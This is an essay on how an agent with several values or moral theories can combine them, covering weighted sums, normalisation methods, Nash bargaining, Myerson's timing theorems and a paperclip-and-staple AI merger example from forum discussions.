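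A commenter on the post objected that Pareto-optimality is a very weak standard. An agent with ten values might face three options. Option A scores 100 on the first value and 0 on the other nine, B scores 99.99 on the first and 50 on each of the others, and C scores 99.98 on the first and 45 on each of the others. A is Pareto-optimal but C is not, because B is better than C on every value. Yet almost anyone would prefer C to A. For A to maximise a weighted sum, the first value would have to count at least 5,000 times as much as the other nine combined.

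The commenter argued that real agents choose between imperfect methods, and that a method that usually finds C may be preferable to one that guarantees a Pareto-optimal result but tends to choose A. One reply was that requiring Pareto-optimality rules out many unreasonable policies and no reasonable ones. That is a good reason to look for B, but it doesn't help an agent that can't find it. Likewise, if a foundation's staff care about both sides and can't find the joint plan, they have no reason to replace their (5, 5) with (10, 0).

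### One feasible set at a time

Wei Dai, another commenter on the post, argued that an agent could make a Pareto-optimal choice from every set of options without settling on one weighted sum. The green and red foundation is an example. In either year alone, no division of the $100 is better for both sides than an even split. But the even split maximises a weighted sum in year 1 only if one red counts as much as three greens, and in year 2 only if one green counts as much as three reds.

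Stiennon replied that if an agent can commit itself, and has a probability for each set of options it may face, it has only to choose one policy for its whole life. By this standard the even split is not Pareto-optimal, because it produces 200 of each over the two years when 300 of each is possible. An agent that chooses its whole policy without waste will act on the same weights in both years.

Wei Dai answered that the weights still depend on what the agent expects. Suppose a foundation always chooses the best policy that produces equal expected amounts of green and red. If it expects every year to resemble year 1, its policy maximises a sum in which red has three times the weight of green. If it expects every year to resemble year 2, the weights are reversed. The foundation's rule and its attitude to green and red are the same in both cases, so its weights don't purely represent its values,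 as another commenter also warned. Stiennon added a note to the post accepting that it is unclear whether an agent should set the weights using its current or earlier beliefs.

### Acting on a weighted sum without computing one

The theorem describes which policy the agent follows, but not how the agent arrives at it. Wei Dai illustrated this with two ways to program a machine that makes a joint decision for two people. In the first, the programmers work out the frontier of the feasible set and use a bargaining rule to choose a point on it. They calculate the weights from the slope at that point and give the machine the weighted sum to maximise. In the second, they give the machine both utility functions and the bargaining rule, and it chooses the point itself.

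If the bargaining rule selects the joint plan in the earlier example, the first group of programmers finds (7, 7) before it has any weights. It can then choose equal weights and have the machine search the four plans again, but the machine will return the same answer. Wei Dai asked why anyone would do this. The reply was that the theorem shows only that they can, and Stiennon later agreed that an agent whose policy happens to maximise a function need not compute expected values.

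An explicit sum can still be useful for an agent whose judgment is unreliable. One commenter cited early research on statistical prediction that fitted a simple linear formula to an expert's past judgments. The formula often did better than the expert on new cases because it captured much of the expertise and fewer of the mistakes the expert made when tired. The commenter thought that a formula based on a person's choices might serve that person's values better than decisions made on the spot, although important life choices would require much more data. This argument is about human error and doesn't depend on the Pareto theorem.

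### The food-and-water objection

The theorem also assumes that U1 and U2 are the things the agent ultimately cares about. A commenter objected that this can go badly wrong when one value is of little use without the other. Suppose U1 is your supply of food and U2 is your supply of water, each counted up to 1,000 units. The number of days you survive is

0.001 × food + 0.001 × water + the smaller of the two.

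Suppose you can have 100 units each of food and water, or 1,000 units of one and none of the other. You would survive for about 100 days with the balanced option and for one day with either extreme. But every weighted sum of the two amounts is higher for one of the extremes, because with weights that add up to 1 the better extreme scores at least 500 and the balanced option scores 100. A coin toss between the extremes is even a Pareto improvement on the balanced option, since it gives you an expected 500 units of each, although you would be dead in a day however the coin landed.

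Another commenter replied that survival is the real value here, and that food and water matter only as means to it. The agent should remove them from its list of values and maximise the number of days it survives.

Stiennon answered that the example doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because a person in this position doesn't want to maximise expected food even when the supply of water is fixed. Someone with 3 units of water and no food would rather have 3 units of food for certain than a 50% chance of 7. The gamble offers more food on average, but the extra food is useless without more water, and half the time the gamble leaves them with no food.

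The objector then changed the example so that you survive for food × water days. With the water fixed at 3 units, each unit of food adds three days, so you do want to maximise expected food. Stiennon replied that this is true only when the amount of water is certain. The theorem requires you to maximise expected food whenever your choice doesn't affect *expected* water. A coin toss between 10 units of both and nothing gives you an expected 5 units of each, and so does a coin toss between 10 units of food alone and 10 units of water alone. But you survive for 50 days on average with the first and for none with the second. Anyone who cares about this difference violates Pareto Indifference, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply either.

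An agent can sometimes keep two values by redefining them. One commenter considered a person who wants both herself and everyone else to be happy, and thinks that either is worth little without the other. If x is her own happiness and y is everyone else's, she can let U1 be the smaller of x and 10y, and U2 the smaller of y and 10x. An outcome with x = 10 and y = 0 then scores (0, 0), as does the reverse, while an outcome with 2 of each scores (2, 2). The balanced outcome now scores higher on both functions than a coin toss between the extremes, so the theorem no longer implies that she should gamble. But this works only because the new functions already include a judgment about how the value of each kind of happiness depends on the other.

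The objection therefore narrows the range of values to which the theorem applies. Stiennon had suggested that someone who cares only about total and average happiness would struggle to avoid Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a sufficiently large population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. If the total has any positive weight in the sum, a large enough population will always score higher. The objector answered that such a person might reject a weighted sum and prefer a function in which further increases in total or average happiness count for less. The objector eventually accepted Stiennon's point about the theorem's assumptions, but whether the things people ordinarily think of as separate values satisfy those assumptions remained open. One person replied, "I'm pretty sure they don't."

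The objection is weaker when the two sides are different people. Food is nearly useless to you without water, but each owner of a shared machine can benefit from it even if the other gets nothing. Rival moral theories are similar, since a low ranking under total utilitarianism doesn't reduce an outcome's value under average utilitarianism. In these cases, a preference for outcomes that satisfy both sides has to come from the agent as a whole, because neither U1 nor U2 contains it.

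## Where do the weights come from, and can they reproduce an even split?

The theorems in the previous section show that an agent that avoids waste acts on some weighted sum, but they don't determine the weights. An agent who is unsure between two moral theories might use her probabilities as the weights. But weights are meaningful only once each utility function has a fixed scale, because rescaling either function can change which option has the highest sum, as it did for Alice.

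Taking the numbers at face value can also make an absurd theory determine every decision. Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. For ten thousand people, the multiplier has more than three thousand digits. Anyone who gives this theory even a one in a trillion chance of being right would end up following it when deciding whether to create those people.

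An agent can get usable weights in two ways. It can *normalise* the functions, putting them on a common scale before adding them. Or it can have the two sides bargain over the feasible set and work out the weights from the point they agree on.

### Equalising the range or the variance

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with two equally likely theories and three options. The last two columns show the effect of dividing the second theory's numbers by ten.

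| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average | Theory 2, rescaled | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

C wins narrowly on the original numbers, but B wins easily after the rescaling, which seems right because B is nearly the best option on both theories. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this rescaling, called *range normalisation*, which makes the gap between the best and worst options the same size for every theory.

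The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that the choice of range is arbitrary, since we could instead equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that some methods are better than others at giving theories "equal say", meaning that equally probable theories should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. Sepielli's alternative does badly because it gives a theory a different weight if we turn the theory upside down, so that its few terrible options become its few wonderful ones.

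They argue that range normalisation fails too. In their example, Sophie gives 99% probability to a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. The other 1% goes to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad under absolutism as the drop from the best outcome to the worst is under utilitarianism. Saving a family of four covers only about two ten-billionths of that drop, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her probability for absolutism is only one in a hundred million.

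The absolutist theory gets so much influence because it puts nearly all acts at one end of its range or the other, while the utilitarian theory places only extremely rare outcomes there. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore favour equalising the *variance*, the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. Suppose one theory gives fifty options a value of 0 and fifty a value of 1, while another gives one option 0, one option 1 and the other ninety-eight roughly a half. The ranges are equal, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.5 for the first and about 0.07 for the second. Equalising the variance makes the small differences among the second theory's ordinary options count about seven times as much, relative to the first theory, as they would under range normalisation.

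The choice of method often matters less than this suggests. Alice judged her £20 meal to be worth as much as protecting six children. If she considers only the meal, the £20 donation and £10 on each, the meal would be worth 7.2 children under range normalisation and 7.0 under variance normalisation. With any of these weights, she should spend £10 on each.

Armstrong worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but he worries that variance is sensitive to irrelevant details. Suppose situations A and B are equally likely, and that U1 has something at stake only in A and U2 only in B. Now suppose that in A the agent also notices whether a distant star looks slightly redder or slightly bluer than expected, with equal probability. The star's colour affects neither function. But a policy can now make a different choice for each colour, and a policy picked at random will often choose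 well for one and badly for the other. This pulls U1's values towards the middle and halves their variance, so U1's weight rises by about 41%, while the range stays the same. Armstrong concludes that the range method, "simplistic though it is", has all the nice formal properties on his list, although he finds it odd that the worst possible policy matters so much.

The agent must also decide which options to include when normalising. A *narrow* method equalises the theories afresh in each decision, which treats every decision as equally important to every theory. It can also lead to cyclic choices. For example, three equally probable theories might rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In a choice between two options, narrow range normalisation gives each theory an equal stake, so the majority wins. The agent then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues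 show that every narrow method of this kind can produce cycles. They prefer a *broad* method, which sets the scales once, using the agent's original probabilities for all the sets of options she might face. They admit that this would be much harder to use, since Alice would need to know how her £20 compares with every other choice she might have had.

### Bargaining for the weights

In bargaining theory, each side measures its gains from the *disagreement point*, which is what each would get if they failed to agree. The *Nash solution* is the feasible point that maximises the product of the two gains. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* is the best feasible point at which each side gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. Neither solution requires the two utility functions to share a scale. Multiplying U2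 by 100 multiplies every product of gains by 100 and leaves every fraction unchanged, so both solutions stay the same.

An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows how the two can differ. Abdullah has four grant applications and is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter or only humans do.

| Application | All creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
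| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the two views are equally likely and the rat research is left out for now. Let the disagreement point be the worst that each view could get from the other three applications, (10, 0). The gains are then (0, 10) for cash, (10, 0) for leaflets and (5, 9) for the disease project. The Nash solution is the disease project, since the product of its gains is 45 and no lottery between applications gives a higher product. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each side must get the same share of its maximum gain of 10. Abdullah would fund the disease project with probability 5/7 and the leaflets with probability 2/7, which gives each side an expected gain of about 6.4.

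The Nash solution also determines a pair of weights. Let the gains at the Nash point be g1 and g2, both positive, and let the gains at any other feasible point be h1 and h2. Suppose the agent moves to the other point with a small probability ε and otherwise stays at the Nash point. The product of the expected gains is then

(g1 + ε(h1 − g1)) · (g2 + ε(h2 − g2)) = g1·g2 + ε[g2(h1 − g1) + g1(h2 − g2)] + ε²(h1 − g1)(h2 − g2).

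When ε is very small, the last term is negligible. If the expression in square brackets were positive, the lottery would therefore have a higher product than the Nash point, which is impossible. So g2·h1 + g1·h2 is at most 2·g1·g2, and dividing by g1·g2 gives

h1/g1 + h2/g2 ≤ 2.

The Nash point scores exactly 2, so it maximises the weighted sum in which each side's weight is 1 divided by its gain. For Abdullah, the weights are 1/5 and 1/9, a ratio of 9 to 5.

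A side that gains little from the agreement gets a large weight, reflecting its strong bargaining position, because it loses little by walking away. The two sides' weighted gains are also equal, with each contributing exactly 1 to the total of 2. Matveenko (2011), in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, credits Lloyd Shapley with introducing weights in 1969 that link the Nash solution to both the utilitarian rule, which maximises a sum, and the egalitarian rule, which equalises gains. He points out that this leaves open how the weights might form.

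If the two theories aren't equally likely, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each gain to the power of its theory's probability before multiplying. By the same argument, the weights become p1/g1 and p2/g2.

The disagreement point is harder to choose for one person than for two. If two firms can't agree about their machine, something will happen to it, and that outcome can serve as the disagreement point. There is no such outcome when Abdullah's two moral views fail to agree, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say the task is to choose a disagreement point that makes the theory give good results. The choice can change what he funds. If the disagreement point is set at each view's worst result across all four applications, the rat research moves it to (−50, 0). The gains become (60, 10) for cash and (65, 9) for the disease project, with products of 600 and 585. Abdullah would then fund cash transfers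 because of an application he would never approve.

Range normalisation has the same fault. With three applications, both views have a range of 10, and the disease project has the highest sum. Adding the rat research widens the first view's range to 70, which cuts its weight to a seventh of the other's and again makes cash transfers win. In both cases, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose using only Pareto-optimal options to set the disagreement point or the scales.

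If an agent already splits its resources, the result of its two separate plans is a natural disagreement point. In the earlier example, separate plans gave (5, 5) and the joint plan gave (7, 7). Bargaining from (5, 5) leads to the joint plan with equal weights. It can't lead to (10, 0), which a careless choice of weights would allow.

### When does a weighted sum divide the money?

Suppose an agent has £100 and gives £x to the first side, with U1 = √x and U2 = √(100 − x). Maximising a weighted sum then gives the first side a share of w1²/(w1² + w2²), as it did for the earlier donor with square-root returns. The results are very different if returns are constant, so that U1 = x and U2 = 100 − x.

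| Weights | Division with square-root returns | Division with constant returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | £50 and £50 | Every division ties |
| 1.01 to 1 | About £50.50 and £49.50 | £100 and nothing |
| 2 to 1 | £80 and £20 | £100 and nothing |

With diminishing returns, a weighted sum can reproduce an even split, and small changes in the weights make small changes in the budgets. With constant returns, an even split is optimal at only one ratio of weights, where every other division is equally good. If one charity then becomes 1% more effective, maximizing the weighted sum means giving it the whole budget.

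*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor whose two moral theories disagree only about which charity should get her money. An initially plausible proposal is that she give 60% to one theory's charity and 40% to the other's. Weights of about 1.22 to 1 would produce this split if the good each charity did were proportional to the square root of its funding, but if returns were constant, no weights would make the split better than every alternative.

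If her probabilities are 60% and 40%, the Nash solution gives her a 60/40 division in both cases. But with constant returns the resulting weights are 0.6/60 and 0.4/40, which are equal. Probabilities of 90% and 10% would give a 90/10 division and, again, equal weights. An agent that bargained and then kept only the weights would therefore have no record of how it had agreed to divide the money.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report that many people in this position are strongly drawn to splitting. The Nash solution produces a split, but they doubt that it does so for the right reason. It ranks a 60/40 division no higher than a lottery that gives the whole sum to the first charity with probability 60% and to the second with probability 40%, because each side's expected utility is the same. Most people who want to divide their donations wouldn't be as happy with the lottery. Partly for this reason,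 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a normalised sum in their 2019 draft, but in the published article they call the choice between the two approaches an open question.

### Paperclips and staples

An even split can also be the worst possible compromise. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two corporations that can either trade or merge. The AIs would merge by building a third AI to act for both, and he thought this might be much more attractive to them than trading.

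He soon found a difficulty, which he described in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In his example, one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same goal for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for example if they fight a destructive war or each convert half of the universe.

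Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI build a third AI that maximises the sum of their utilities, and that it could reach the paperclip goal with probability 0.51 or the staple goal with probability 0.49. It will put everything into paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this and will refuse to merge. Changing the weights doesn't help much, because with a slightly larger weight on staples the merged AI will put everything into staples, and then the paperclip AI will refuse. Dai argued that the two AIs need a merged agent that prefers a 50/50 chance of either goal to pursuing one for certain, and an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a lottery to every one of its prizes. He concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an "irrational" one, and that the standard notion of rationality may not be adequate for agents that represent groups.

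One reply was that the AIs should toss a coin they both trust before merging, then build an AI that pursues only the winner's goal. A fair toss gives the paperclip AI a 25.5% chance of success and the staple AI a 24.5% chance. The new AI is Bayesian-rational because the toss takes place before it exists, so it doesn't need to value lotteries.

The coin need not be fair. Suppose that without a merger, the paperclip AI would have a 20% chance of success and the staple AI a 10% chance. Both would then gain from any toss that picks paperclips with a probability between about 39% and 80%. The Nash solution is the midpoint of that range, about 59%.

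I think the reply solves Dai's first problem. The merged AI could toss the coin itself if it gave the paperclip goal a weight of 0.49 and the staple goal a weight of 0.51, because the two plans would then tie. But if it learned anything that changed the odds before the toss, the tie would disappear and one side would lose its chance. Tossing the coin before the merger avoids this risk.

### Reaching every point on the frontier

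A weighted sum can single out some points on the frontier but not others. Suppose that the second side always has constant returns, so that U2 = 100 − x, and that the first side has constant returns up to £50 and gradually diminishing returns after that:

- U1 = x if x is at most 50
- U1 = x − (x − 50)²/100 if x is more than 50

No weights make the even split the only best choice. With equal weights, every division that gives the first side £50 or less scores 100, and every other division scores less. If the first side's weight is even slightly higher, the best division gives that side slightly more than £50. If its weight is slightly lower, the best division gives that side nothing.

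A *tie-break* solves this. The agent maximises U1 + U2 and, if several policies tie, chooses the one with the highest U1. This gives each side £50. Breaking ties in favour of U2 would give the second side everything. To reach a point between those two, such as (25, 75), the agent can choose the tie-break at random at the start. A fair coin gives (50, 50) or (0, 100) with equal probability, so the expected utilities are (25, 75).

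In general, an agent with two utility functions can reach any point on the frontier by choosing weights, adding a tie-break where needed, and randomizing between the resulting rules where the frontier is straight. If the frontier has only straight edges and sharp corners, the agent doesn't need tie-breaks, because each corner has weights that select it alone and every point on an edge is a lottery between that edge's two corners.

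The weights alone may therefore leave much of the decision open. In Abdullah's case, weights of 9 to 5 give the disease project and the leaflets the same score, so those weights fit both the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

### Choosing before the weights exist

Wei Dai's objection about programming a machine, in the comments on *A fungibility theorem*, applies to any weights that come from a bargain, because the agent has to make the decision before it can calculate them. For example, each Nash weight is 1 divided by a side's gain, and the agent doesn't know the gains until it has chosen an outcome.

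With equal weights, the two people who pooled their money for a lottery ticket bought the lemur ticket. Another commenter supposed that not taking part would give the first person a utility of 0.635 and the second a utility of 1. The koala ticket would then give them gains of 0.025 and 0.24, and the lemur ticket gains of 0.005 and 0.86. The Nash solution maximises the product of these gains, so it picks the koala ticket, at 0.0060 against 0.0043. The first person gets his way because he has little to gain from a deal. If they can spin a wheel to choose the ticket, the Nash solution gives the lemur ticket a 43% chance, and the weights come out at 31 to 1 in the first person's favour.

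The commenter then added a ticket with a good chance of winning an ibis, which the first person desperately wants. He now has a lot to gain from a deal, so his bargaining position is much weaker. The weights change even though neither person feels any differently about the other animals. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) goes further and describes bargaining solutions that calculate separate weights for each outcome, so no single pair of weights can be written down in advance.

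The pair could avoid the circularity by settling the weights before they see any tickets. The same commenter suggested normalising their utilities in some way and then weighting each person by the money they put in. If they scale their utilities so that the range from the worst prize to the best is the same for both, and contribute equally, the lemur ticket scores 0.68 and the koala ticket 0.53. A new ticket for the same animals wouldn't change the weights. However, they would lose the protection of bargaining, because the ticket with the highest weighted sum might leave one of them worse off than staying out.

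Stiennon replies that an agent able to commit itself only has to choose one policy for its whole life. This doesn't remove the circle, since the agent must find that policy before it can calculate the weights. But the weights can be useful afterwards. Suppose the green and red foundation bargains over both years together, starting from nothing for either side. It then chooses the better of its two policies, with equal weights. In year 2 its staff need only those weights to see that all the money should go to red. If the foundation instead applied the Nash solution separately each year, it would return to the wasteful even split.

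Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a similar problem involving moral decisions. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, under which the donation matters most, and common-sense morality, under which the killing matters most.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
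|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny applies the Nash solution to both decisions together, she lets the two people die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, a combination worth 9 under each theory. If she applies it to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected result is (0, 0). She would do best to bargain over every decision she will ever face, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this completely impractical, and they see no principled way to choose a smaller set. A sum with fixed weights avoids the problem when the two issues are separate under each theory. With equal weights, Jenny would choose the (9, 9) option whether she took the decisions together or one at a time.

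## Must the bargain be struck once and never reopened?

In the comments on *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, the objector to splitting claimed that the two sides should do all their bargaining at the start and never change the resulting weights. Whether this is good advice depends on what the sides know when they bargain and whether the side that later does badly can leave the agreement.

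### Before and after a coin toss

Suppose the two sides share a budget of £100, and a fair coin will decide how useful the money is to each. If it lands heads, a pound produces 3 units for U1 or 1 for U2. If it lands tails, a pound produces 1 unit for U1 or 3 for U2. Neither side gets anything without an agreement, so the disagreement point is zero.

If the sides wait for the coin and then apply the Nash solution, they will divide the money equally. After heads, giving £x to the U1 side makes the product of the gains 3x(100 − x), which is highest at x = 50. The U1 side gets 150 units after heads and 50 after tails, and the U2 side gets the reverse, so each side gets 100 in expectation.

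If the two sides bargain before the coin toss, they can agree to give the whole budget to whichever side can use it better. Each side then has a 50% chance of getting 300 units, so each expects 150 on average. The green and red foundation example works the same way, except that it uses the calendar instead of a coin.

As with the foundation, an even split fits opposite weights after heads and after tails, while the contract made before the toss uses equal weights however the coin lands. Each side gains 50 units from the objector's rule because the weights under that rule don't change with the toss.

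### Keeping the agreement

After the toss, one side has 300 units and the other has none. The loser would get 50 units from a new Nash bargain, so it wants to reopen the deal. If both sides know in advance that the loser will succeed, each can again expect only 100 units.

They could write some protection into the contract by reserving £s for the loser. Each side would then expect 150 − s units, one fewer for every pound reserved. If they reserve £50, the loser has no grounds for complaint, but neither side gains anything from bargaining early.

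Repetition can sometimes replace a binding contract. Suppose the toss recurs every year, and if a loser reopens the deal, the arrangement ends and the sides bargain after each toss from then on. The loser who reopens gains 50 units now but loses an expected 50 in every later year. If each year has the same chance of being followed by another, the loser does better to accept its loss as long as it expects at least one more toss on average. Repetition no longer protects the deal if both sides know which toss is the last. The loser of that toss will reopen the deal, so the loser of the one before has no reason to accept its loss either, and so on back to the first toss.

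Two firms can bind themselves to a bargain by signing a contract that a court will enforce. A person can't do this with her two moral views, but she doesn't need to, because she alone controls her money. She only has to be *dynamically consistent*, meaning that when the time comes she still wants to carry out the plan she chose at the start.

Someone who keeps reapplying the Nash solution may never act. Suppose she must give a £100 voucher to one of two charities, and each of her two utility functions gains 100 units if its own charity receives the voucher and nothing otherwise. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains. That product is zero if she simply picks a charity, but a fair coin toss gives each function an expected gain of 50, for a product of 2,500, so she tosses a coin. If she applies the same rule again after each toss, before handing over the voucher, she will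 have to toss again every time and will never give it away.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that the Nash approach violates the independence axiom in this way. The axiom implies that if the two gifts are equally good, a lottery between them is no better than either. They don't treat the violation as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to maximising expected value must break one of the expected-utility axioms. But the person with the voucher needs to stop bargaining once she has tossed the coin.

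### Myerson's theorems

In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved two theorems about which rules give the same result before and after the uncertainty resolves. The rules choose a point from each feasible set. These sets are convex and *comprehensive*, meaning that if the sides can reach some pair of utilities, they can also reach any pair that gives neither side more.

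Under the first theorem's linearity condition, choosing early gives everyone the same expected utility as waiting. A Pareto optimal rule that meets this condition must be utilitarian, so it maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with the same weights in every feasible set. Under the second theorem's weaker concavity condition, choosing early leaves nobody worse off than waiting. This theorem also requires Pareto optimality and *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that a chosen point remains the choice when some of the other points are removed. The rule must then be either utilitarian or egalitarian, where an egalitarian rule equalises the sides' gains on some fixed scale.

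The coin example has a different result under each kind of rule:

| Rule | After heads | After tails | Expected result of waiting | Result of choosing early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | (300, 0) | (0, 300) | (150, 150) | (150, 150) |
| Equal gains | (75, 75) | (75, 75) | (75, 75) | (150, 150) |
| Nash solution | (150, 50) | (50, 150) | (100, 100) | (150, 150) |

Both sides gain from using the Nash solution early here, but Myerson's second theorem implies that this can't always happen. The Nash solution satisfies Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives and is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it must violate concavity in some cases.

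For example, suppose that after heads the two sides have £100 to divide, with each pound worth 1 unit to whichever side gets it. After tails they can approve a project worth 80 units to U1 and 20 to U2, which needs the consent of both. If they wait until after the toss to bargain, they split the money evenly after heads and approve the project after tails, so the U1 side expects 65 units and the U2 side expects 35. If they apply the Nash solution before the toss, the U2 side gets £80 of the £100 after heads, to make up for its smaller share of the project. Each side then expects 50 units, so the U1 side would rather wait.

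The sides can avoid this problem by treating the result of waiting as the disagreement point. In this case they would keep (65, 35), since no contract is better for both. In the first coin example they would still move from (100, 100) to (150, 150).

Both kinds of rule in Myerson's theorems need a fixed exchange rate between the sides, which the Nash solution was meant to avoid. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian* (2018) examines a possible compromise, the *relative utilitarian* solution, which divides each side's gain by the largest gain it could have had, then maximises the sum. This solution replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weak form of linearity and doesn't depend on the scale of either utility function. The paper finds that, compared with the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the relative utilitarian solution is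 efficient when judged before a lottery over future bargains is drawn.

The agent still has to decide when to measure the largest possible gains. After heads, they are 300 and 100, and every division of the money has the same score, so the agent might choose the even split. Before the toss, the largest expected gain is 200 for each side, and the contract that gives each side an expected 150 scores higher than any other.

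Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, reaches the same solution by asking which bargaining rules fit the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fits them. Peitler requires that randomising over different actions never make the parties strictly better or strictly worse off, which rules out the endless tossing over the voucher. The later version, *Rational Bargaining* (2026), states this as two axioms. A rule that selects an option when randomising is impossible must still select it when randomising is possible, and a rule that selects two options must also select any lottery between them. The later version also acknowledges that people may care about the procedure as well as the outcome, and someone who does could reasonably prefer the toss.

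### What the sides already know

Early bargaining can also provide insurance. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) considers a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier that will share a profit. The supplier knows whether its chip will be old or new, and the manufacturer knows the same about the other components. Each gives the other an even chance of having new hardware, and each will learn what the other has when production starts. The manufacturer cares only about its average profit, while the supplier's utility is the square root of what it receives.

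| Components | Chip | Total profit | Supplier's share, Nash solution afterwards | Supplier's share, payment fixed by chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | $12M | $4M | $3.5M |
| Old | New | $12M | $4M | $4.5M |
| New | Old | $9M | $3M | $3.5M |
| New | New | $15M | $5M | $4.5M |

Under the Nash solution, the supplier's income depends on the manufacturer's components. The second contract removes this risk without changing the supplier's average income, and the manufacturer still expects $8 million whichever components it has. The improvement is small, worth less than $20,000 to the supplier for either chip. But de Clippel and colleagues show that when the frontier is smooth, a contract that applies the Nash solution separately to each possible state of the world is almost always inefficient at the time of signing.

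A third contract would pay the supplier $4 million in every case, which would insure it against having an old chip as well. A supplier that already knows its chip is new would do better with $4.5 million. It would have wanted the extra insurance only before it knew which chip it had.

The later two sides bargain, the fewer risks they can insure each other against, because they already know how some of those risks turned out. This supports striking the bargain at the first moment, as the objector proposes. But a person who begins to take a second moral theory seriously at forty already knows a good deal about how much she can achieve by each theory's standards in the rest of her life, so even her earliest possible bargain comes too late for some of that insurance.

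### One large bargain or many small ones

For moral theories, the earliest and largest bargain would cover every decision in a person's life. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain why bargaining over one decision at a time can do so much worse. Suppose two theories disagree about which of two options is better. For each theory, we can assign 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other, and let the disagreement point be (0, 0). If the first theory has probability p, and a lottery selects its favourite with probability q, the Nash solution maximises

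q^p · (1 − q)^(1 − p).

This is highest when q = p, so the chance of acting on each theory equals that theory's probability. The size of the stakes has no effect, because assigning 1 and 0 in every decision gives all decisions equal importance.

Suppose a person gives one theory 90% weight and another 10%, and faces ten decisions on which the theories disagree. Each decision is worth 1 unit under the first theory. Under the second, one decision is worth 11 units and the other nine are worth 1 each.

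| | First theory (90%) | Second theory (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate bargains | 9 | 2 |
| One bargain over all ten | 9 | 11 |

In separate bargains, the second theory has a one in ten chance of winning each decision. In the single bargain, it gives up the nine minor decisions and wins the important one for certain. The first theory does equally well in both cases.

Neither bargaining nor maximising expected utility is practical over a whole life at once. But someone who maximises expected utility can usually take one decision at a time and reach the same answer as they would by considering their whole life. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property *small-world consistency*, and the Nash solution lacks it.

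The person could bargain once over a rough forecast of her life and afterwards use only the resulting weights, which in the example are 11 to 1 in favour of the first theory. Taking the decisions one at a time, she would then make the nine minor ones as agreed. But the important decision would be an exact tie, so she would also have to remember which theory she had promised it to.

### Facts that nobody had worked out

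The advice to bargain early works best when the sides know what is feasible and are unsure only about how events will turn out. In the 2011 thread, the proposer's doubt about keeping the original coefficients concerned *logical facts*, which follow from what the agent already knows but hasn't worked out. The person who replied didn't know how to make decisions under uncertainty about such facts in general, but suggested trying to assign them probabilities and include these in the first calculation.

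The sides could replace the coin with the trillionth digit of π. If neither knows whether that digit is odd or even, each would still expect 150 units from the same contract. But the loser might feel differently than after a coin toss, because it could have won the toss but was always going to lose on the digit.

A fact that nobody thought of is harder to deal with. An agent in an earlier example had plans worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7), and bargained to reach (7, 7) and equal weights. Suppose it now discovers that a plan worth (16, 0) was feasible all along. With equal weights, the new plan scores 16 and the old one 14, so the agent switches to the new plan and the U2 side gets nothing.

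Whether the old weights treat the U2 side fairly depends on how likely the two sides would have thought it that such a plan would turn up, and they never considered the question. If they had known about the plan from the start, the Nash solution would have given it only a one in nine chance of being adopted, for expected utilities of 8 and about 6.2, which seems a strong reason to reopen the bargain. If they had instead thought there was a 10% chance that such a plan would turn up, the Nash solution would have had them adopt it whenever it did, as the equal weights recommend. The U2 side would have accepted the small risk of getting nothing, and the expected utilities would have been 7.9 and 6.3.

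### Past or present beliefs

An agent that has never bargained faces a related problem when it first adopts a weighted sum. Suppose a foundation has always split its money evenly, and the coin has just landed heads. The even split wastes nothing given what the foundation now believes, because any change would hurt one of the sides. But given what it believed yesterday, the split was part of a wasteful policy, and the U2 side should get nothing today.

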